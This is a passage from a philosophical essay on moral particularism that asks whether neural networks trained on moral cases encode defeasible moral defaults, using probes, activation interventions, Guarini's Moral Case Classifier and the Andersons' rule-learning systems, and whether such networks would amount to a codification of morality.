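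The philosopher Andy Clark, who is also a connectionist (someone who models thought on neural networks), thinks stated rules are mainly tools that people use together. For example, when Muslim parents want their daughter excused from activities that bring her physically close to boys, and the head teacher wants to let the girl decide, each side has to state the principles behind its view before they can look for a solution. Tsu replies that people can also explain themselves with a story or the details of their own circumstances. He adds that even if stated rules are useful in this way, they summarize earlier judgments and don't govern what anyone sees as wrong. If Tsu is right, a network with no such rules inside it could still take part in moral discussion, provided that something else could state the rules for it.

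### The similarity space

We can treat the 24 hidden values for a case as the coordinates of a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini trained the network to classify cases as permissible or not, without giving it any information about which cases resembled each other. As a by-product, training placed some of the 326 points close together and others far apart.

Nobody can picture 24 dimensions, so he used a standard technique, principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it in which they are next most spread out, and so on. He drew each case as a cone whose position, height, width, tilt and colours showed 14 of these directions.

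The first direction separates the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Within each group, a case's position depends on its features. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents move a case further into the impermissible side, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering move it the other way. The fifth direction, which he drew as the height of each case's cone, shows a similar pattern among the permissible cases. The cones are tall for cases in which someone escapes an imposed burden or many innocent lives are saved, and taller still for cases with both.

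He then looked at one case of killing to escape a burden, in which Jill also avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified it as impermissible, but he found that it was closer to the centre of the permissible cases than to the centre of the impermissible ones. He takes this as a model of how a person can condemn an act and still find it similar to acts she accepts.

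The result depends on how one measures distance. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a group is. In one dimension, it is the distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the impermissible cases have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the permissible cases have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. A case at 3 is nearer to 0 than to 10, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3 from the impermissible group and 7 divided by 4, or 1.75, from the permissible group. It therefore counts as closer to the permissible group, because that group is more spread out. Something like this could have happened in the network's space. Guarini accepts that another measure might give a different result, and says that his argument depends on how the cases cluster by feature rather than on the choice of measure.

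### Contributory standards or something looser?

Guarini interprets the space using what he calls contributory standards, which state whether a feature counts for or against an act. In the weak version he prefers, a feature always counts in the same direction, but its strength can vary. Self-defence, for example, may count in an act's favour and also reduce how much the killing counts against it. The standards can include enablers and defeaters, as long as there aren't too many for a person to reason with.

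His main evidence comes from testing the features separately. The network classified killing alone as "impermissible". To test freedom from a burden alone, he replaced the word "kills" with a code the network had never been given, making the input in effect "Jill *blank* Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results". The network classified this as "permissible", but it gives "impermissible" when both features are present. The simplest explanation is that killing counts against the act, freedom counts for it, and killing outweighs freedom.

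The hidden values for one such case, however, were closer to the permissible group. Guarini attributes this to the network's two sets of weights. Freedom counts for more than killing in the first set, which produces the hidden values, but killing counts for more in the second, which turns those values into the output. Each factor pushes in the same direction at both stages.

He contrasts this with three kinds of holism. On the most radical, killing-to-escape-a-burden counts against an act as an indivisible whole, and its parts contribute nothing. That would leave unexplained why adding the same feature to different cases moves them in the same direction. On a less radical view, the parts do contribute, but a feature's direction in one case has no bearing on its direction in another. He argues that a learner of this sort could never generalize and would have to store every case separately.

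Generalizing requires some regularity, but the regularity can lie in how features combine rather than in any one feature. For example, driving on the left is correct in Britain and wrong in France, and neither country is the default. Someone who has learned this can tell which side is correct on a British or French road she has never seen, even though driving on the left is neither correct nor wrong by itself. Small networks with hidden units can learn combinations like this one.

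Dancy's own view, which includes default reasons, is the most moderate of the three. Guarini objects to Dancy's claim that a default reason needs no explanation when it counts in its usual direction. In one example, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the many people behind him will die unless they get out. In the first version they can escape only by killing him, in the second only by wounding him gravely, and in the third he just has to make a small effort when they ask. The killing is morally much more like the wounding than like the request. This makes sense if the killing still counts against the act even though the lives saved outweigh it. Otherwise the first version, like the third, would have nothing bad in it. But people who had assumed that saving the lives cancels the wrongness of the killing need this explained, even though the killing counts in its usual direction.

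The cave example is a good argument that the killing is outweighed. It is a weaker argument against default reasons, because Dancy can say that a reason may count in its default direction without everyone noticing it. The example also suggests a use for similarity spaces, whoever is right about Dancy. If the reason against lying is absent in Diplomacy, a false promise of peace should be close in the space to an invasion without any promise. If that reason is only outweighed when someone lies to the murderer, the lie should be some distance from the same rescue without a lie. One could look for this difference in a network, after allowing for the somewhat different values that any two descriptions will produce.

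In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini also suggests that a victim's blamelessness may strengthen a reason against killing that exists either way. He is responding to the view that killing counts against an act only in some circumstances, such as when the victim is blameless. If killing helps explain why cases seem similar whether or not the victim is blameless, that is some evidence that it always counts against an act.

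Particularists have good replies to the reading of the 2013 network, one of which concerns its design. The output unit computes a weighted sum of the 24 hidden values, so a successful network has to place most permissible and impermissible cases on opposite sides of some line or plane. It is therefore unsurprising that the hidden values vary most along the direction that separates the two groups. Almost any rule the network could have learned would have had the same effect.

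The training cases matter even more, because Guarini chose both the features and the verdicts. In the cases he describes, no feature needs to count for one act and against another. For example, revenge never counts in favour of a killing, and self-defence never counts against one. A network trained on such cases would show each feature contributing in a steady direction, whether or not morality works that way. To test Dancy's view, the training set would need features that reverse, such as pain that counts against a burn but in favour of a feat. Guarini also warns that what is true of such a simple network may not be true of more complex ones.

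Particularists can also question whether the standards are in the network. He calls them "implicit" in the weights, meaning that it is useful to describe the network in these terms. But a description can be useful without matching anything the network uses, just as an equation can describe a planet's path without being inside the planet.

### What it takes to encode something

To show that a network encodes a feature, such as an act's being a lie, we need evidence of three things:

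- Information about the feature is present in the network's activations.
- Someone can read that information out by a simple method.
- Changing that part of the activations changes the verdict in the way one would expect.

A probe provides evidence of the first two. To build one, researchers run the network on many descriptions, some of which contain a lie, and record the activations for each. They then train a second, very simple program to predict from the activations alone whether the description contained a lie, and test it on new descriptions. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, it finds a direction in the network's activation space along which lies differ from other acts.

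The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might work out for itself whether someone lied. The input text already contains all the information needed, so a second large network could find the answer from almost any record of the input. If every test description of a lie uses the word "lied", the probe may detect only the word. A good set of descriptions would include lies that the text never calls lies, and people who speak of lying while telling the truth.

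Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. For example, a probe could probably detect from the hidden values of the Moral Case Classifier whether the killer was Jack or Jill, since both names are part of the input. But if the training cases were properly balanced, the name would not affect the network's verdict.

For the third kind of evidence, researchers have to intervene. They stop the network partway through its calculation, change some activations, and let it continue. Suppose h is the list of activations and d is the direction that the probe found, scaled to have length 1. The amount of the feature in h is h·d, which one gets by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. To remove the feature, one replaces h with

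h − (h·d)d

and to add more of it, which researchers call steering, one replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the size of the push. With only two activations, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h·d is 3, and removing the feature leaves (0, 4). Another kind of intervention copies activations from a run on one description into a run on another, for instance from a lie to a colleague into a truthful reply to the same colleague.

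If the network encodes lying and uses that encoding in its verdicts, removing the lie direction should make its verdict on a lie to a colleague milder without changing its verdict on a theft. A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. Without these comparisons, a verdict might have changed only because the researchers damaged the network.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues provided all three kinds of evidence that a network represented something simpler than a moral feature, the state of a game board. They trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could identify which pieces were on which squares from the model's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a board with one piece altered, the model's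 predictions changed to moves that would be legal on that board.

In the experiments on the Moral Case Classifier, features such as killing clearly affect where a case lies in the space, so the network contains information about them, and a simple method reveals some of it. But replacing "kills" with a blank doesn't show which internal state carried that information, because it changes the input and may change everything the network calculates afterwards. With only 24 hidden values, it would be easy to find the direction that separates killing from allowing to die, remove it from a case, and see whether the output moved towards "permissible".

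A network needs more than one feature to encode a moral default. To handle Diplomacy as Lance and Little describe, it would need to represent both that the act is a lie and that its being a lie counts against it. Probing for these two features would be an internal version of the output test. A probe for the first should respond to the lie to the colleague, the lie to the murderer and the lie in Diplomacy. A probe for the second should respond to the lie to the colleague and, on the usual reading of the case, the lie to the murderer, but not to the lie in Diplomacy.

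### A moral direction in language models

According to Fraser and colleagues, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues (2022) defined a "moral direction" in the spaces where models such as BERT and GPT-3 represent text. They scored phrases by their position along this direction, and the scores agreed well with people's ratings of whether the phrases described socially acceptable behaviour. Nobody had trained these models to make moral judgments. Katharina Hämmerl and colleagues extended the work to several languages, but it remained unclear whether the moral norms that models pick up differ much between languages.

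This finding is about BERT and GPT-3, early language models that are now many generations old. It is good evidence that these models contain information about social approval and that this information is easy to read out. The agreement with people's ratings does not by itself show that the models use the information when they produce text.

A single direction also can't reveal a default, because it assigns only one score to each phrase. As with Delphi's judgments, that score doesn't show whether a reason is absent or outweighed. A direction fitted to general approval may also reflect the tone of the words. The phrase "killing time" would be a useful test, since a model that responded to the word "killing" should give it a bad score.

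Researchers could extend the method by finding a direction for the contribution of one feature, such as lying. For many acts, they would record the activations with and without a lie, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and compare the difference in ordinary conversation with the difference in games. If the model treats the players' agreement as a defeater, part of the difference should disappear in games, while the part that encodes the statement's falsity should remain. Removing the part that disappears should then make the model more lenient about ordinary lies without changing its scores for lies in games.

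### A test for the explanatory asymmetry

All this would show at most that a network encodes a default with a defeater, which Horty and Väyrynen could accept as easily as Lance and Little could. Lance and Little's view is distinctive because it claims an explanatory asymmetry, that we have to understand the exception through the ordinary case and not the other way round. Interventions might be used to look for a similar asymmetry in a network. If the network derives the exceptions from the ordinary case, then disturbing its representation of the ordinary case should disrupt the exceptions too, while disturbing its representation of the exceptions should leave the ordinary case intact. This is only a proposed test, and it needs several refinements.

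Pain is the easiest example because it seems to reverse direction. Suppose that pain ordinarily counts 4 against an act, but counts 2 in favour in a feat such as a marathon. Two networks could produce these numbers in different ways. The first calculates how bad the pain is and then, if the pain is part of a feat, counts half that amount in the act's favour. The second has one calculation for pain outside feats and another for pain in feats, and neither uses the other's result. The table shows how much the pain contributes in each network, where a minus sign means that it counts against the act.

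| Intervention | First network: burn | First network: marathon | Second network: burn | Second network: marathon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| Disable the ordinary badness of pain | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Disable the treatment of feats | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically until someone intervenes on their internals. Removing the ordinary badness of pain eliminates the credit for enduring it in the first network but not in the second. Disabling the treatment of feats leaves the burn at −4 in both. The first network's treatment of feats therefore depends on the ordinary badness of pain, but not vice versa. The asymmetry would lead us to expect this one-way dependence, which the second network lacks.

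The researchers must disable the badness of pain rather than the information that there is pain. Both calculations in the second network depend on that information, so removing it would bring both to zero, and the network would seem to pass the test. This is why it matters to separate whether an act has a feature from how that feature counts.

Lying in Diplomacy needs a different version of the test. Lying about troop movements doesn't count as wrong in the game, so disabling the ordinary wrongness of lying would change nothing, however the network worked. Researchers should instead test a lie that the players' agreement doesn't cover, such as a claim that an opponent's child is hurt. If the network derives its verdict on this lie from the ordinary wrongness of lying, disabling that reason should make the network classify the lie as acceptable. A network with a separate rule about children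 and games would still classify it as wrong.

Passing this version would show that the network reuses its ordinary treatment of lies. McKeever and Ridge would call that trivial, because any system that applies "lying counts against an act unless something defeats it" has to use the first half of the rule when nothing defeats it. A more demanding test would show whether the defeater depends on the ordinary wrong. Researchers could train a network on text about an invented community in which whistling near people wrongs them, with no mention of games or permission. If the network treats an agreement as giving up a claim, it should classify whistling as acceptable among people who have agreed to it, but as wrong when a bystander who has not agreed can hear. If researchers then removed the wrongness of whistling from the network, agreements about whistling should stop making any difference, while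 agreements about lying should work as before.

Frequency could also produce a misleading result. Ordinary lies are probably much more common in training text than lies in games, and a network may learn the common case first and then add corrections for the rare ones. The exceptions would then depend on the ordinary case only because they are rare. Testing for this requires a second network, trained on text in which most lies are moves in a game. If that network treated ordinary lies as corrections to its treatment of lies in games, the dependence in both networks would reflect frequency.

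A failure would also be hard to interpret, because large networks often hold the same information in several places, and disabling one copy may change nothing. The failure would be stronger evidence if the same intervention clearly affected ordinary lies.

Neither the Moral Case Classifier nor the moral direction comes close to meeting this test. Guarini changed the inputs and studied where the cases fell, but he did not disable any internal state, and the cases he describes contain no reversals. The moral direction gives a single score for approval, with no separate representation of an ordinary reason and its exceptions. Small networks would still be a good place to begin, because the experimenter chooses every training case and so controls how common the exceptions are. The Moral Case Classifier needed only about 60 training cases, and a training set covering pain in burns, punishments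 and marathons need not be much larger.

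## Whether a network that holds defaults has codified morality

Suppose researchers found that a large network encodes a default against lying, and that an agreement to deceive defeats it. Since the network's weights are a finite list, it is tempting to conclude that somebody has now done what McDowell thought impossible and codified morality, or at least the part of it that concerns lying. Whether that follows depends on what "codify" means. A codification could be any of these:

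- a finite procedure that yields a verdict on each case;
- a statement short enough for a person to take in and reason with;
- a principle that explains why acts are right or wrong, rather than merely matching the verdicts;
- a guide that someone can apply without further judgement.

### A finite procedure

Every trained network is a finite procedure. Guarini's Moral Case Classifier has only about 800 weights, so a person could work out its verdict on any case by hand. A language model has billions of weights and may choose its words partly at random, but if we always take its most probable answer, it gives one verdict for each description of a case.

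This sense of codification is too easy to satisfy, because even a network that classified every act performed on a Tuesday as wrong would meet it. The weights codify the network's own verdicts, and they codify morality only if those verdicts are correct.

Correct verdicts alone would not give generalists the moral principles they want. Acts cannot differ morally without some non-moral difference, a thesis philosophers call supervenience. So if a right act and its world are described completely in non-moral terms, any act that fits the description is also right. Joining all these descriptions with "or" gives a supervenience function, a necessary truth about right acts with no exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both generalists and particularists usually deny that this function, or the generalization from any one description, is a principle. Someone who looked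 up a lie to a colleague would learn that it was wrong, but the entry would include the liar's shoelaces as well as the colleague's trust, without indicating which mattered.

Nobody can write down the supervenience function, although it is correct by definition. A network is written down in its weights, which take up far less space than a list of all the cases it can judge, so its verdicts must have some regularity. This makes the network a better candidate for a principle than the supervenience function, though its verdicts may be wrong and the regularity might still be very complicated.

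### Compressing a million cases

Suppose we describe acts by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the act is a lie and whether it saves a life. There are 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, possible cases. A table with one line for each would fill 21 volumes of 500 pages, at 100 lines to the page. But if lying is the only thing that is ever wrong, and it has five exceptions, six lines can replace the whole table:

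1. By default, a lie is wrong.
2. It is not wrong if the hearer has agreed to a game of deceit.
3. It is not wrong if it saves a life.
4. It is not wrong if someone forced the speaker to tell it.
5. It is not wrong if it protects a surprise that the hearer asked for.
6. It is not wrong if the hearer would use the truth to commit a crime.

Half of the cases, 524,288, are lies. A lie is wrong only when all five exceptions are absent, which is true of 16,384 cases, or one lie in 32. The default is a good summary even though most of the possible combinations are exceptions to it. (Most lies that people actually tell probably involve none of the five.)

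Exceptions can have exceptions. A seventh line could specify that the agreement to play does not excuse a lie about an opponent's child. An eighth could restore the excuse if the players are on a murder-mystery weekend and have agreed that false news from home is part of the plot. Each new level adds one line. If each level depends on one more yes-or-no feature, it applies to only half as many cases as the level before, so the first ten lines settle all but about one case in a thousand. An endless series of exceptions could not be written out in full, but a short list could still closely approximate it.

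Weighing is harder to express as a list. Suppose each of 20 features counts equally against an act, and an act is wrong if it has at least ten of them. That rule takes one sentence to state, but a list of the ten-feature combinations that make an act wrong would have 184,756 lines. The length of a codification therefore depends on whether its vocabulary suits the subject. A compact codification of a morality that contains both defeaters and weights would need defaults to state the defeaters and arithmetic to state the weights.

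A table that gives a yes-or-no verdict for each of 1,048,576 cases can be filled in 2^1,048,576 ways. Most of these tables can't be described briefly in any vocabulary, because there are far too few short statements to cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A network that judges new cases well must have found some regularity, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued about children, but people may still be unable to state that regularity in six lines.

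To find out, researchers could write a short list of defaults and compare its verdicts with the network's on new cases. The overall rate of agreement would be misleading. In the example, the network condemns the act in only 1.6 per cent of the million cases, so a list that permitted everything would agree with it 98.4 per cent of the time. Measuring agreement separately for the acts that the network condemns and the acts that it permits would be better, because that list would score zero on the first group and 100 per cent on the second.

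Researchers should also change one feature at a time and check whether the list's verdict changes whenever the network's does. They could then add lines to the list and plot how its agreement with the network improves. If a dozen lines reproduced nearly all of the network's verdicts and nearly all of its changes of verdict, the network would have a short codification. If agreement were still rising slowly after 10,000 lines, the network probably would not have one, at least in that vocabulary. Even a list that matched the network's verdicts might not describe how the network reaches them. Researchers would need probes and interventions to find that out.

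### Short enough to survey

In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. The limit depends on human minds, and he thinks it could change if evolution or brain implants changed them. His example of a standard that is too long would fill 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes, but he suspects that even one volume would be too much.

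A standard that people can't survey may still be useful to a machine. Guarini points out that the operating system Debian 4.0 has over 200 million lines of code, which he estimates would fill about 1,000 volumes. At the same density, with one weight per line, Delphi's 11 billion weights would fill 55,000 volumes. The weights of a language model are therefore not a codification that people can survey. A network could have one only if someone found a much shorter statement that reproduced its verdicts.

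Length matters here because people ask one another for reasons, and Guarini holds that an account too long to survey could play no part in that exchange. A person accused of lying can reply that everyone at the table had agreed to it, but she can't reply with 55,000 volumes of numbers.

Guarini also doubts that a surveyable standard could capture everything that matters without using moral terms. Suppose we say that a promise binds only if it was permissible to make it. This standard is short, but it leaves us to work out which promises are permissible. In Guarini's example, Habib may promise to take Jasmine to a parade because he is her father, but a stranger may not do so without consulting her parents. Permissibility depends on family and professional ties and on earlier promises, so replacing the word "permissible" with non-moral descriptions might take a very long list.

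### Systems that print their rule

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed systems that learn from cases, as a network does, but output an explicit rule. In 2006, Anderson, Anderson and Armen described MedEthEx, which learned to decide between three of a doctor's prima facie duties when they conflict. In the type of dilemma they chose, the duties could combine in 18 ways, and the system produced a principle covering all of them from four training cases.

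Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, recovered this principle with a more general program that begins with no duties. An ethicist supplies them by entering cases. In the example, a machine reminds a patient to take some medicine, the patient refuses, and the machine must either notify an overseer or not. The ethicist judged that it should notify the overseer if missing the dose would harm the patient or if the dose would make debilitating symptoms vanish, but not if the dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable.

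Each act gets a score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. At first, the two cases about benefits had the same scores but opposite verdicts. The program flagged the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by giving the larger benefit a score of 2 instead of 1. The program then produced a rule with three clauses. One act is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

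- It is better at preventing harm by at least 1.
- It is better at benefiting the patient by at least 3.
- It is worse by at most 1 at preventing harm, at most 3 at benefiting the patient and at most 1 at respecting the patient's autonomy.

When only a little comfort is at stake, notifying scores +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. Notifying is 2 points better on benefit, too little to satisfy the second clause, and 2 points worse on autonomy, too much to satisfy the third. Not notifying satisfies the third clause, so it is preferable.

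Anderson and Anderson then added a patient who doesn't respond to the reminder. This case had the same scores as the case of minor comfort, but the ethicist thought the machine should notify. The ethicist removed the contradiction by adding a fourth duty, to maintain interaction with the patient. Ross would have expected this kind of failure. A person had to notice what was different about the new case before the program could revise its rule.

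In a second example, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014) considers a car that can take control from its driver. The paper uses five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The table shows how much better or worse the preferable act scores than the alternative on each duty.

| What the driver is doing | Preferable act | Difference in scores |
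|---|---|---|
| Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | Autonomy +2 |
| Drifting in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take control | Lane +2, autonomy −2 |
| Speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | Autonomy +2, speed limit −2, harm +2 |
| Braking for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | Collision +1, autonomy −2, harm +4 |
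| Speeding greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | Autonomy −2, speed limit +4 |
| Failing to brake for a person ahead | Take control | Autonomy −2, harm +2 |

The program begins with a permissive rule that ranks all acts equally. It then raises the minimum scores until the rule no longer contradicts any of the ethicist's verdicts. If one clause can't fit all the cases, the program adds another. After the first four cases, an act is preferable if it is better by at least 1 at staying in lane or at preventing a collision. It is also preferable if it is worse by at most 1 on staying in lane and on autonomy, and by at most 3 on harm.

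We can apply this rule by hand to the last case, from which the program had not yet learned. Leaving the driver in control is better by 2 for autonomy and worse by 2 for harm, so it meets the final condition. Taking control meets none of the conditions, so the rule would leave the driver in control while the car heads towards a person. Once the program learns from that case, it has to find a rule that fits it. A network trained on four cases could make the same mistake, but nobody could discover it by reading the weights.

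These rules are finite procedures that a person can survey, at least within one narrow type of dilemma, and Guarini also notes how limited the medical domain was. The rules are weaker as explanations. Anderson and Anderson can trace each clause to the cases that produced it, and they think this helps justify what the machine does. This shows where the threshold of 3 came from, but it doesn't explain why a large benefit justifies overriding a patient's refusal. A person must also make the moral judgement of how much harm or disrespect each act involves before the program can apply the rules.

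### Matching and explaining

Väyrynen points out that even if all sound moral judgements conform to some true principles, it doesn't follow that the moral facts depend on those principles. Similarly, a tide table can predict the tides without explaining them. A network that always gave the right verdict would match the moral facts, but its weights would not make a lie wrong, since the lie would be just as wrong if nobody had trained the network.

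The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two accounts of how a moral principle could explain why an act is wrong. Gideon Rosen and David Enoch hold that the principle is part of what makes the act wrong, much as a law is part of what makes an act illegal. Selim Berker, in a 2019 paper, holds that the non-moral facts alone make the act wrong, and that the principle contributes to the explanation by referring to them. A network's weights explain why the network output "wrong", but they do not explain the act's wrongness in either of these ways.

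Someone might still find an explanatory principle by studying a network. Suppose interventions showed that its verdicts on lies depend on an internal state that represents whether the hearer is entitled to the truth. We could then write down the principle that a lie is wrong because it betrays a trust the hearer is entitled to. If true, this principle would be a codification of the explanatory kind, but deciding whether it is true would take the same moral arguments as if a philosopher had proposed it.

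### Berker's combinatorial function

The first sense of codification may still be a problem for particularists, because some of them have denied that any finite formula could yield correct verdicts. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, uses the term "combinatorial function" for whatever takes all the reasons in a situation, with their directions and weights, and returns the verdict.

Particularists deny that this function has a finite formula, and Berker doubts they would be willing to give up that denial. If there were a formula, philosophers could debate whether the right act is the one with the highest total or any act with a high enough total, and particularists think such debates are misguided.

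Berker argues that particularists who keep the denial can't explain what a reason is, ruling out the possible explanations in turn. Ross's explanation would be that lying is a reason against an act if the act would be wrong when nothing else mattered. But whether that is true doesn't vary between situations, so lying would have to be a reason against an act in every situation, which a holist denies.

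Another explanation is that the act would be less wrong if it did not involve a lie. A holist can't rely on this either, because removing the lie might change how the other facts count. In Dancy's example, friendship is a reason to do something for a friend, although doing the same for someone who is not a friend might be even better.

Particularists could say instead that a reason against an act contributes to making it wrong. Berker replies that this makes sense only for certain combinatorial functions. Suppose reasons in favour of an act have positive values and reasons against it have negative values, and that one reason, r₁, is −3 and another, r₂, is 2.

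| How the reasons combine | Total without r₁ | Total with r₁ | Effect of the reason against the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | 2 | −1 | Lowers the total |
| r₁³ + r₂ | 2 | −25 | Lowers the total |
| r₁² + r₂ | 2 | 11 | Raises the total |

With the third formula, a reason against the act strengthens the case for it, so it is hard to see how that reason counts against the act. Berker calls a function quasi-additive if reasons for an act always raise the total and reasons against it always lower it. Particularists need the combinatorial function to be quasi-additive, but most functions are not. Since they believe nobody can write this function down, Berker thinks they have no grounds for claiming to know that it is quasi-additive.

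Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that a function can be quasi-additive without having a finite formula. For example, reasons against an act might count double in some situations but not in others, with no finite way to specify which. A reason with weight −3 would then contribute either −3 or −6, but it would always count against the act. A particularist could observe this in every situation she considers, and have some evidence that it holds generally, without knowing the whole function.

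Dancy may not want this defence, since he compares reasons to rats that are supposedly on the same side but may turn and fight each other. Lechler gives an example of what Dancy might mean. The band at a bar plays badly, which is a reason not to go. You then learn that it plays folk music, which you don't much like, but this makes you less reluctant to go because bad playing bothers you less in folk music. The folk music is still a reason not to go, but it also weakens the other reason, and the second effect is larger. On this reading, each reason still counts in its own direction.

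Lechler's reply seems to show that the particularist position is coherent. But it does not answer Berker's further worry about how anyone could learn enough about morality to know that no finite formula captures it.

### Would a network that judged well refute particularism?

Berker reports that some critics of simple moral theories think morality could not, even in principle, "be programmed into a computer". They would be wrong if a network gave the correct verdict in every possible case. Its weights would be a finite formula for getting from the facts to the verdicts, even if nobody knew how to separate that formula into reasons and a way of combining them.

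A good test result doesn't show that a network has codified morality, because the network may fail outside its training. Particularists make a claim about an unlimited variety of situations, but any test has a limited number of cases, and a finite table can always reproduce the verdicts on those. Even being right about every description of up to 1,000 words wouldn't be enough. There are finitely many such descriptions, so a table could in theory list the correct verdict on each, whether or not morality has any principles. Success on unfamiliar cases would be evidence of a regularity, but the regularity might still fail somewhere, as the rule from the first four driving cases did.

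Particularists can also reply that the input already contains moral judgement. Someone who writes that a person betrayed an innocent friend has already made much of the judgement that the act was wrong. A network that condemns the act might have learned only how words such as "betrayed" relate to "wrong". Particularists disagree about whether this would matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, McNaughton and Rawling accept principles that link one moral idea to another, such as that an act's being just is a reason in its favour. Dancy does not accept even these, so a network of this kind would be more of a problem for him.

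Researchers could reduce the moral content of the input by describing only what people did and knew, or by giving the network a video. This would bear on an argument that some particularists take from McDowell, that ideas such as cruelty are "shapeless". In the strongest version, cruel acts have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. If a network could pick out new cruel acts from neutral descriptions, those acts would probably share some non-moral pattern, even if the network needed people's judgements during training to find it. But a full description of the pattern might be far too long to survey.

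A more general difficulty for the attempted refutation is that particularists have always accepted that some people are morally wise. If a wise person's brain works by finitely describable physical processes, then it too is a finite procedure for producing her verdicts. A network that judged as well as she does would be a second example of something particularists already accept. They would have to give up the claim that no machine could judge well, but they could still deny that morality has principles that people can state or that explain why acts are wrong.

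### Applying a rule without judgement

Codification in the fourth sense leaves nothing to judge, unlike an ordinary guide such as "no vehicles in the park". A network seems to come close, since a user can enter a description and read the verdict, but she still has to decide what to include in the description and whether to trust the verdict when the case is unusual. A utilitarian also needs a great deal of information before applying her principle, but much of it concerns what will happen, which is not a moral question. Choosing the morally relevant facts for a network is partly a moral question, so the network removes judgement only from the step between description and verdict. A network that worked from unedited recordings would leave the user less to judge.

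Lance and Little's defeasible generalizations leave a great deal to judgement. Philosophers dispute whether they nevertheless codify morality. One argument that they do is that anyone can write down "lying is wrong", and there may be few enough such generalizations to fit on a page. Horty's logic shows that one can also write down how defaults interact. If such generalizations explain why acts are wrong, they seem to be the principles that particularists said we could do without.

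On the other side, the sentence "lying is wrong" doesn't specify which conditions are privileged or what follows when they don't hold. Two people could accept the same list of generalizations and reach opposite verdicts on a lie in a new game, because only one of them understood what the players had agreed to. The list would then contain only part of what a wise person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether further principles, which that person grasps only implicitly, could capture the rest. This question is close to a dispute Gilbert Ryle began in the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something consists in knowing truths.

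A defender of codification can answer that every rule takes some skill to apply. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise accepts that A is true and that if A is true then B is true, but refuses to conclude B until Achilles adds a premise stating that B follows. When he does, the tortoise demands another, and so on without end. No list of premises can replace the ability to draw a conclusion, yet few people conclude from this that logic has no principles.

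This answers the objection that a code must contain the skill of applying it. But applying moral defaults takes more than the ability to draw conclusions. Someone can apply a rule of logic to sentences about soccer without knowing anything about soccer, whereas the players in Lance and Little's example need to know why smaller teams call for smaller goals. The defaults are therefore short and perhaps explanatory statements, but not procedures that yield verdicts by themselves. A network that applied them well would supply such a procedure, but a person could not acquire the skill by reading its weights.
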